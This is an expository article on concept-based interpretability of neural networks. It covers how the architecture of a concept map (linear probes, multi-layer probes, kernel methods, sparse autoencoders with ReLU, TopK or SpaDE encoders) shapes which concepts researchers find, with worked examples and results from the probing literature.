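# How the Architecture of the Concept Map Affects the Concepts Found in Neural Networks

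## What is a concept map, and what can vary in its architecture?

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains neural networks through properties a person can name, such as whether a photograph shows wheels, a sentence is in French, or a film review is favourable. These properties are called *concepts*. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of unlabelled numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, none of which has to correspond to a concept. Researchers therefore fit another function, the *concept map*, which takes this list and returns a score for each concept.

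A concept map has its own architecture, with one or more layers and sometimes a constraint that keeps nearly all its scores at zero. Researchers may fit the map to a network that is already trained, or train the two together. These choices affect which concepts researchers find, and therefore how much of an explanation they can attribute to the network rather than to the map.

### From input to concept scores

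The network under study is the *backbone*, B. For an input x, such as an image, the backbone's activations at one chosen layer form a vector h = B(x), called the *representation* of x. The concept map g takes h and returns the concept scores c = g(h). Any later layers of the backbone compute the network's output from h.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits g into two steps. The first step extracts a representation of the concept, which can be a number, a vector, or a grid with one value for each region of an image. The second step turns that representation into a score between 0 and 1. In TCAV, a method from 2018, a user supplies images with and without the concept (stripes, for example). The first step then computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the second returns 1 if the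 result is positive and 0 if not.

Many methods add a second map that takes c as input. This map can be a decoder, which approximates the representation h from the scores. *ConSim* (2025) maps the representation to concepts, maps the concepts back to an approximate representation, and passes that through the network's remaining layers to produce an output. The second map can also output a prediction directly. For instance, a concept bottleneck model predicts a bird's species using only scores for things like wing colour.

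A decoder gives a way to check how much the scores retain. Suppose the later layers never change the output by more than L times the change in h. Then, as Kůr and colleagues prove,

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where both errors are root-mean-square averages over inputs. If the decoder rebuilds h well, the scores hold enough to reproduce the network's outputs. The bound covers any encoder and decoder, however one obtained them. That generality has a cost: two maps can rebuild h equally well from quite different concepts, and the bound treats them alike.

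### Labels, frozen backbones and interventions

When labels exist, the concept map is a *probe*. Researchers train it to predict a concept they chose beforehand and can check its predictions against the labels. Without labels, the method must produce candidate concepts itself, usually by rebuilding h from a limited set of components, and a person then names each concept by looking at the inputs that score highest on it. There are no labels to check these concepts against, so the architecture probably has more influence over the result.

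The backbone may also be frozen or trained jointly with the concept map. Changing the map leaves h unchanged if the backbone is frozen, but changes h under joint training because the backbone adapts to the map. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers jointly trained networks, which produce predictions and explanations together. It argues for them on the grounds that explanations fitted afterwards often fail to capture how a trained model processes its inputs. But joint training produces a new network, which is little help to someone who wants to understand one already in use. It can also allow leakage, where the prediction uses information in the concept scores beyond the concepts they are named for.

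Finally, researchers can observe the scores by computing c for many inputs and comparing it with labels or human judgement. They can also intervene by changing a score, or the part of h that supposedly holds the concept, then running the rest of the network and checking whether the output changes as expected.

### Three maps and their sizes

The smallest concept map has no parameters and treats individual neurons as candidate concepts, as Network Dissection does for image classifiers. Most maps learn weights. The table gives three common designs for a representation of 768 numbers, the width of the language model GPT-2 small. W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants (biases), and φ is an activation function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

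| Map | Formula | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | c = Wh + b | 100 concepts | 76,900 |
| One hidden layer | c = W₂φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ | 256 hidden units, 100 concepts | 222,564 |
| Sparse autoencoder | c = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂c + b₂ | 12,288 latents | 18,887,424 |

The linear layer has 769 parameters per concept, made up of 768 weights and one bias. For a single concept, the network with 256 hidden units has 197,121, about 256 times as many. With 100 concepts, the ratio falls below three because all the concepts share the hidden layer. This sharing also means that the labels for one concept help shape the features available to every other concept.

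Without the activation function φ, the two layers multiply out to W₂W₁h plus a constant, which is another linear map. Depth and width enlarge the family of functions only if there is a non-linearity between the layers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is by far the largest map in the table, but each of its latents, the units that serve as candidate concepts, has just 769 parameters in the encoder. Each latent computes the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, then applies a ReLU. Unlike a probe, which is trained to fit labels, an SAE is trained to minimise its reconstruction error, the squared distance between h and the rebuilt ĥ, together with a penalty on active latents.

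*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why that penalty is essential. If we replace the code c by Mc, where M is any invertible matrix, and the decoder weights W₂ by W₂M⁻¹, the two changes cancel and ĥ stays the same. So reconstruction by a linear decoder cannot, on its own, single out one set of concepts among infinitely many mixtures of them. With a separate penalty on each latent, the formula's only remaining symmetries are reordering the latents and flipping their signs, though this does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same latents. The sparsity rule can also take a different form, such as a hard cap that keeps only the few largest latents, and changing the rule changes which mixture is optimal.

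An encoder can also be an optimisation routine rather than a layer. ICE, a method for image classifiers, learns a set of non-negative concept directions, then for each new image numerically finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct h. Its decoder is linear but its encoder is not, so one has to state separately whether each is linear.

The second map of a concept bottleneck model can also vary in its input. For each concept, it can receive a probability, the raw score before the model converts it to a probability, or a whole vector. Kůr and colleagues note that such vectors can carry predictive information beyond the concept's own score.

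### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear maps are the default in this field. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) describes linear models as the starting point for supervised methods on trained networks, with kernel methods (a non-linear alternative) among the later extensions. The main justification is an idea about how networks store information. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, or linear subspaces, of their representations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it as a sum of concept vectors. With a coefficient for the strength of each concept, the sum reads

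h = b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ,

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i and cᵢ its strength. If this is how h works, finding a concept means finding a direction, and a linear map is the natural tool.

The hypothesis is attractive because, if it were true, one could interpret and control a model with plain linear algebra, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They also found that people meant at least three things by the hypothesis. The first is that differences between matched pairs, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", lie along a common line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a fixed vector to h changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

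These senses do not always coincide. A probe trained on text in which French passages are mostly about men may learn to use maleness as a clue to French, as Park and colleagues note. Yao and colleagues stress a purely mathematical difference as well, which is that a probe's weights and a steering vector (the vector one adds to h) respond differently to a change of coordinates. If both are (1, 1) and we multiply the first coordinate of h by ten, the steering vector must become (10, 1) to have the same effect as before, and the probe's weights must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, drops from 1 to about 0.2, even though the network's behaviour is unchanged provided its later layers undo the rescaling.

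*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a substantial fraction assume it in order to justify a linear method. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some features linearly. Counterexamples are evidence against the strong version. For instance, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it doesn't specify which features are linear and so allows for any exception.

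Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, layer, concept and dataset, then asking whether any linear map brings the average error below a stated tolerance. This gives a claim that can be refuted case by case. Their best illustration is a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the stone on a square as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99%. An earlier study of such a model had concluded that its representation of the board was non-linear, so whether a concept counts as linear can depend on how it is worded.

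*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports another argument for linear maps: a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable in its last layer, so probes on that layer should be linear too. This argument covers only the last layer, as do the mathematical results that Lee and colleagues survey, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, and nobody has yet explained why. Linear decodability is also a decent heuristic for what a later part of the system could easily read. These arguments make a linear map a sensible first try, but they are a weak reason to try only linear maps, because a good result from a linear map is little evidence of what a non-linear one would have found.

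### Present, encoded in this form, used

If a concept map scores well, we might conclude that the information is *present* in h, that it is *encoded in a particular form*, or that the model *uses* it. A toy case shows how these claims differ. Let h consist of two numbers, p and q, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the concept be "p and q agree".

The information is present, since p and q determine whether they agree. But it is not encoded linearly, because no linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right. A map with two hidden units gets all four, because ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q) equals 2 when the numbers agree and 0 when they differ. This leaves open whether the network represented agreement or the map computed it from p and q. Researchers try to measure a probe's ability to compute such answers itself by using control tasks, in which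 the probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

Whether the network uses the agreement between p and q depends on the later layers. If they use only p, flipping q changes the agreement but not the output. If they compare p with q, the network uses the agreement even though every linear probe at this layer fails. So a linear map's failure to find a concept doesn't prove that the concept is absent or unused.

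Presence is the easiest of the claims to establish. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an arbitrarily powerful probe measures, in the limit, the mutual information between h and the concept, that is, how much h reveals about it. If the backbone has discarded nothing, h reveals everything about x, including properties the network does not use. Real probes are weaker, and *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the restriction part of the definition by fixing a *probe family*, the set of functions from which training picks one. Accuracy is always relative to a probe family. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but low accuracy may only mean that the probe was not expressive enough (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). One response, reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is to report accuracy against complexity for a range of probes.

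Claims that a network uses a concept need interventions, and even interventions involve a choice of map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm decides whether the members of each pair match, then compares the two results. Researchers looked for groups of neurons that represented these intermediate results and found none. When they rotated the layer's coordinates first, they found the results, and intervening on them had the effects expected from the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues conclude that such claims are relative to the class of maps one allows. They also mention a further requirement, that a representation must be able to be wrong, as when the network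 treats an unequal pair as equal and gives the wrong answer because of it.

Two linear maps can both be accurate and still give the same concept very different directions. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted linear concept vectors for 32 concepts to one scene classifier, using two different collections of labelled images. On average, a vector ranked a random image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in one collection and 88% in the other. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08 and a slightly negative one for "rock". Both maps were linear, so only the data differed. Some of the gap may be harmless, because weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary change the angle a lot but the scores very little. Still, this leaves two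 candidate directions for "rock" in this network, and their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

Changing the architecture can also cause such a disagreement. A linear probe and a deeper one may predict the same labels equally well from different features of h, and two sparse autoencoders may reconstruct h equally well from different latents. If two equally accurate maps yield different concepts, we can't use accuracy to decide which one describes the model.

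## Does a probe read a concept out of the model or compute it?

Researchers train probes, so a probe can be accurate for two reasons. The network may have already computed the concept, leaving the probe only to read out the result, or the probe may have learned to compute the concept from other information in the representation. Most of the arguments about how to tell these apart date from 2016 to 2022 and concern language models that are now obsolete, but researchers still rely on those arguments when choosing probes.

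### The exclusive-or example

This example reverses the concept in the previous section's toy case. The representation is still h = (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally likely. The concept is now "a differs from b" (exclusive-or).

A linear probe predicts "differs" when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. It classifies (1, −1) and (−1, 1) correctly only if w₁ − w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. By the same reasoning, it classifies (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correctly only if c ≤ 0. So a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Two ReLU units again get 100%, this time by computing ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which equals |a − b|.

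The information needed to compute the concept was in h, but the probe did the subtraction and took the absolute value. Suppose the backbone's next layer also computes |a − b|. A linear probe will first find the concept perfectly at that layer, where the backbone has computed it, whereas the two-unit probe will find it one layer too early.

The two-unit probe can fit all 16 ways of labelling the four inputs "yes" or "no". (A linear probe can fit 14, all except exclusive-or and its opposite.) The two-unit probe's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that h has anything to do with this concept in particular. A real dataset has too many possible labellings to try them all, but one can check how well a probe does on arbitrary labels.

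### The case for simple probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. A classifier has to make its classes linearly separable by its last layer, and a linear probe measures how close each earlier layer is to doing so. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth. A layer cannot add information about the class that its input lacked, so the layers must have reduced the error by changing the form of the information. Such changes don't always require training. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut the probe error from 8% to 2%.

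A linear probe can also memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

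They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, again with a random version of the task as the control. The bilinear probe in the table scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
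| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Parent word | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Parent word | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the hidden layer adds only 0.1 points of accuracy but much more capacity to memorise. Cutting it to ten units recovers some of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and was then the usual remedy, did not help on this task. For parent words, however, the probe with a hidden layer was over three points more accurate than the bilinear one, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function misses some of ELMo's information about syntax.

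ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags.

Hewitt and Liang also found what may be a small case of a probe computing a feature. The probe with a hidden layer often tagged the last word of names like "Environmental Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspected that the larger probe had detected "ends like a plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and then combined them. But the larger probe was still more accurate overall, so Pimentel and co-workers thought the simpler one would mislead people more often.

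A control task of this kind detects whether a probe has memorised its labels, but not whether it has computed the concept. Suppose a and b are two coordinates of a large representation, and the rest encode which word is present. A small ReLU probe could learn |a − b| from a few examples but have far too few units to memorise random tags for thousands of words. It would be highly selective even though it computed the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the concept. That conclusion is too strong, because high selectivity only makes memorising unlikely, and the probe may still have computed the concept.

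Accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.5% of random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels.

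A control therefore has to match the shortcut that a probe could take. For tagging, the shortcut is word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), it is a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning. The probes predict whether patching in a state from that reasoning will succeed, and early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, beat this control, by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 respectively on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

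### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between h and the concept label T. Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; h) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | h).

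H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before h is known, and H_q(T | h) is the average negative log probability (base 2) that the probe assigns to the true label. The bound gets closer to the true value as the probe's predictions improve.

In the exclusive-or example, H(T) is one bit and h determines T, so the mutual information is one bit. The bound from the two-unit network can come as close to one bit as we like. A linear probe that outputs probabilities minimizes its average surprise by answering 50% every time, which gives a valid but useless bound of zero.

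Their second step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing h cannot increase its information about T. Any information about T that a probe extracts must therefore already be in h. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer. They also object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

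Pimentel and colleagues admit that the argument has strong implications. BERT, a language model from 2018, almost certainly gives every sentence a different representation, so the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We would therefore learn about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

Real probes fall well short of finding all the information in a representation. The same paper compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, since one can work out the word from them. Yet the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, because the probes had too little data to find everything that was there. The argument still holds for claims that information is present, but it doesn't address how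 easily that information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging researchers to define "ease of extraction" properly.

### Ways to account for the probe's work

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease in bits. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels. She can send a trained probe, which predicts most of them, plus whatever Bob needs to correct its mistakes. The *description length* is the cost of both:

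total bits = bits for the probe + bits for the labels given the probe.

One version of the method counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights that need high precision take more bits. In the other version, Alice sends only the labels, in blocks of increasing size. After each block, she and the receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, then use it to compress the next block. If the pattern is easy to learn, the later blocks take few bits.

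On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers predicted 97.5% of real tags and 91.9% of random tags correctly. But encoding the real tags took 85 kilobits, compared with 470 for the random ones. The two versions of the method largely agreed, and Voita and Titov found the results stable across ten probe settings. Researchers still have to choose a prior over the weights for one version, or a training procedure and a schedule of blocks for the other.

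They also have to decide what to compare, because even with one probe and one dataset, the better layer depends on the comparison. Real tags take fewer kilobits to encode from the first layer than from the second (85 against 103), so the first looks better by that measure. But the reduction relative to random tags is larger on the second layer (509 kilobits against 385), so the second looks better by this measure, as it did by selectivity.

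In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot probes' accuracy against their complexity and keep every probe that no rival beats on both. Optimising only one of the two leads to silly results. If only simplicity counted, a code that identifies each word, or even a random vector for each word, would almost always beat BERT, because the word itself is usually enough to predict the part of speech.

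The curve depends on the task and on how one measures complexity. The paper measures a linear probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix or the sum of its singular values, and the complexity of probes in general by how well they fit shuffled labels. BERT did little better than fixed word vectors at labelling single words, but much better at recovering a sentence's full grammatical tree.

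Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a probe family V. The usable information is

I_V(h → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | h),

where H_V is the lowest average surprise that any probe in V can achieve, without h in the first term and with it in the second. For exclusive-or, h has zero bits of usable information for linear probes that output probabilities, and one bit once V includes the two-unit network. If the backbone's next layer computes |a − b|, the linear figure rises from zero to one. Usable information can therefore grow through computation, which ordinary mutual information cannot. This is a more exact account of what Alain and Bengio saw in ResNet-50. It doesn't tell us which V to use.

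Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose taking V from the network itself by giving the probe the same architecture as the component that reads h. They trained a probe shaped like an attention head, the part of a language model that determines which other words each word draws on. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about a sentence's grammatical tree from BERT's best layer. A more constrained probe, like those in earlier work, extracted at most 23.

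But when they used the weights of BERT's own heads, none produced anything much like a grammatical tree. The heads could extract the tree, but it remains open whether they do, perhaps jointly. I think this is the best-motivated choice of family, although several components may read the same h, and the researcher has to choose among them.

### When the architecture changed the finding

The best-known example is the Othello-playing model from the previous section. A linear probe can read the board state from this model when the stones are labelled "mine" and "theirs", but researchers first labelled them black and white, and a non-linear probe seemed necessary. The evidence for a non-linear code looked strong because editing the board state that the non-linear probes found changed the model's moves.

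Colour is again an exclusive-or, this time of ownership and turn. A stone is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "theirs" and white is to move. If the model represents ownership and turn along separate directions, a linear probe cannot fully recover colour, but a non-linear probe can compute it by combining the two. The non-linear probes correctly detected the board, but their results were misleading about how the model represents it. Using only linear probes for colour might have missed the board entirely.

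In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on pictures of cats and dogs with the matching word written on each, so they knew how the captions and classes were related. A picture captioned "cat" is never in the class "dog", and a picture without that caption always is. Their concept classifier copies the architecture of all the layers after the one under study, starts from those layers' weights, and is then trained to detect the caption. With this classifier at the third layer, the two relations scored 0.78 and 0.89, where 0.5 means no relation. With a linear classifier, all the relations they tested scored about the same, including these two.

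The non-linear classifier also inherited the network's weights, so the two classifiers differ in more than linearity. The inherited weights may make its outputs resemble the network's own. In a second network, trained with random captions, the method found no meaningful relation, so it does not always produce a spurious one. Still, the experiment shows only that the linear classifier failed at this layer, not how much of the improvement came from the inherited weights.

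Kernel methods give another kind of non-linear map. In TCAV, the weight vector of the linear classifier is called a *concept activation vector*. *Concept activation regions*, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2022, replace that classifier with one that compares h with stored examples. It adds up the examples' labels (+1 or −1), each multiplied by a weight that shrinks with the example's distance from h, such as exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²). If the stored examples are the four exclusive-or cases, with equal weight apart from distance, the sum is (1 − e^(−4γ))² when a and b differ and the negative of that when they match, so the classifier gets all four right.

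Bíla and Farkaš say in *In Search of Meaning* that regions have better overall concept accuracy than vectors. Their own small experiment on handwritten digits used only regions, so it doesn't show whether the kernel was necessary. A region also lacks a vector's single direction, which is useful because one can add it to h or compare it with the network's gradients.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, notes that one can often rotate a concept activation vector a fair amount before its classification loss rises much. His alternative finds pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two concepts, then fits a vector that points the same way as the differences within these pairs. Both methods are linear, but they give different directions: in a small digit classifier, moving h along Walker's vector raised the target digit's score more than moving it along the concept activation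 vector, for almost every pair of digits.

A search can also choose the architecture. A *mapping network* is a small network that takes activations from a frozen network and outputs a named concept, and a search can vary which activations it receives and how many units it has. The architecture chosen depends on the selection criterion. In their eleven-language study, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes of varying depth and width for each estimate and kept the one that predicted best. Voita and Titov let training prune units that took more bits to describe than they saved, which left a small probe for real tags and a large one for random tags. For the exclusive-or of a and b, either search could choose a probe with two hidden units, and we still would not know whether the frozen network itself ever compares a with b.

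### Linear and multi-layer probes on newer language models

*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, presented in April 2026) compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer. The concepts were identity groups, such as gender or ethnicity, across eight datasets. The models included BERT, OpenAI's embedding models, and Llama, DeepSeek and Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. On average, linear probes were better by a negligible 0.08 standard deviations.

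The average combines results that differed by dataset and model. The hidden layer helped on Jigsaw, a large set of online comments, and with some models, including Llama-3.2-1B. The linear probe did better on CrowS-Pairs, a small handcrafted set of stereotypes, and with OpenAI's embeddings.

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the larger probes had learned the concepts or just the quirks of each dataset's labels by training probes on one dataset and testing them on the others. They used mostly models on which adding a hidden layer had improved the probe. They scored each probe by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe. When trained on Jigsaw, the larger probe scored 0.12 higher than the linear one on new Jigsaw comments and 0.04 to 0.07 higher on three other datasets that also cover several identity groups. When trained on SBIC, a smaller hate-speech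 dataset, the larger probe scored lower than the linear one, by as much as 0.14 on another hate-speech dataset. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where the larger probe scored higher even after training on SBIC.

Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many training examples as the other hate-speech datasets, which may explain much of this. Schröder and colleagues recommend starting with a linear probe and trying a non-linear one on larger datasets, with careful validation. But their probes read only the last hidden layer, where a linear probe should be most likely to do well because the model's own output layer is linear. Transfer to new data also can't show whether a probe reads a concept or computes it, because a probe that has learned to compute |a − b| will transfer perfectly to any dataset in which a and b keep their meaning.

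## Why do different sparse autoencoders find different concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, so it can reconstruct the same representations from many different sets of concepts. The set it learns depends on the constraints built into it, including its encoder's architecture.

### One dataset, three sets of concepts

Let the rows of a matrix H be the representations of many inputs. An unsupervised concept map approximates H by a product,

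H ≈ ZD.

Each row of D is the direction of one concept. Each row of Z is a *code*, which lists how strongly each concept is present in one input. As explained earlier, a good fit alone cannot determine D, because any invertible matrix A cancels out:

(ZA)(A⁻¹D) = ZD.

Every method therefore needs a further constraint on Z or D. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats all the concept extraction methods that existed at the time as versions of this factorisation.

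Suppose a network represents a picture by two numbers, how much wheel and how much grass it shows. We have four pictures, (4, 0), (4, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 4), and we want two concepts. *K-means* sorts the pictures into two clusters and replaces each picture with its cluster's average. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) subtracts the overall average, here (2.5, 2.5), and finds perpendicular directions along which the pictures vary most. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) allows no negative numbers in Z or D.

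| Method | Concepts | Plain reading | Code for (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (4, 1) and (1, 4) | "mostly wheels", "mostly grass" | (1, 0) |
| PCA | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | "more wheels than grass", "more of both than usual" | (1, 0.5) |
| NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | "wheels", "grass" | (4, 2) |

PCA and NMF both rebuild the four pictures perfectly, while k-means leaves 18% of their variance unexplained. But PCA and NMF find different concepts, and nothing in H gives a reason to choose one set over the other.

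NMF gives the most natural answer here partly because the example suits it. The amounts are never negative, and some pictures contain only wheels or only grass. But a constraint can narrow the choice of concepts without determining it. If we drop the wheels-only and grass-only pictures, leaving (4, 2) and (2, 4), the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) fit just as well as "wheels" and "grass", also without negative numbers.

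The same differences appear with real networks. According to *A Holistic Approach*, k-means gives extremely sparse codes, PCA gives dense ones, and NMF, which the image methods ICE and CRAFT use, falls between them. NMF reconstructs representations less accurately than PCA, but people find its concepts easier to interpret. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that PCA has the best reconstruction because it has the fewest constraints. However, PCA can assign low importance to a concept because it appears in every image of a class. If every picture of a dog shows the dog's head, "dog head" contributes no variance within that class.

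### How the encoder limits the concepts

In an SAE, there is a less obvious constraint: one small encoder has to compute every code. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write the training problem as minimising

Σ ‖h − zD‖² + λR(z), subject to z = encoder(h),

where R is a penalty on active latents and λ sets its weight. Without the condition on the right, each input could have whatever sparse code rebuilds it best. With the condition, the only codes available are those that a single layer can compute from h.

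That layer first computes a vector of scores, v = Wh + b, with one score for each latent. It then replaces v with the nearest vector in some allowed set, an operation called a *projection*. For a ReLU encoder, the allowed set contains all vectors without negative entries, so (3, 2, −1) becomes (3, 2, 0). A *TopK* encoder also limits the number of non-zero entries to k. If k is 1, the same scores become (3, 0, 0). A *JumpReLU* encoder leaves scores above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which amounts to combining two projections.

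Hindupur and colleagues borrow the term *receptive field* from neuroscience to describe the set of representations that activate a latent. For a latent to respond to only one concept, its receptive field must contain that concept's representations and exclude all others. The shapes that receptive fields can take are therefore the shapes of concept that an SAE can assign to a single latent.

A ReLU latent is active when w·h + b > 0, which means h is on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. With either encoder, a concept can have its own latent only if it is *linearly separable*, meaning a flat boundary divides it from everything else.

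A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k highest. Without biases, doubling h doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the direction of h matters. The receptive field is a group of cones that meet at the origin, or at another fixed point if the SAE subtracts a learned vector first. Concepts must therefore differ in direction. Because k is the same for every input, they should also have about the same *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways a concept's representations vary.

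Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder without either restriction, which they call SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in the space of representations, and the latent's value depends on how close h is to that point:

zᵢ = max(0, t − λ‖h − wᵢ‖²).

Here λ is a learned scale, and t is chosen so that the entries of z sum to 1. This way of turning scores into a code is called *sparsemax*. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3 to three prototypes, t is 0.9 and the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). With squared distances of 0.1, 2 and 3, the code is (1, 0, 0). The number of active latents can thus vary between inputs, and each receptive field is a region around a prototype. A second term in the loss pulls active prototypes towards the data.

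| Encoder | Receptive field | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable; dimensions may differ |
| TopK | Cones from a common point | Separable by angle; equal dimensions |
| SpaDE | Region near a prototype | Separable by distance; dimensions may differ |

Although SpaDE uses distances, it is exactly equivalent to a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases depend on which latents are active. This makes it more flexible than an ordinary ReLU encoder, but it still favours concepts of a particular shape.

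### Four experiments

Hindupur and colleagues began with data whose concepts they knew. They placed six equal clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances of 1 and 3 from the centre. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but no line can isolate an inner cluster, because each one lies within the triangle formed by the outer clusters.

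Each latent's F1 score measures how well it matches a concept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the points that activate the latent belong to the concept) and recall (how many of the concept's points activate it). ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored a perfect 1.0 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE scored 1.0 on both, although it sometimes split a cluster into two. When their codes were dense, all four SAEs had broadly similar reconstruction errors, so one could not have told from those errors which SAE had missed a concept.

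A latent gets the score of 0.5 if it fires on an inner cluster and two outer ones. A better-placed line would let in only one outer cluster, for an F1 of 0.67, so some of the shortfall comes from where training put the boundaries rather than from geometry. Training also partly explains the result for TopK. All six clusters lie in different directions, so TopK should suit them, yet it did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster. The smallest k in the experiment was 4, which is a lot of active latents for points in a plane. The shape of the receptive fields determines what an SAE could learn, but training may find something worse.

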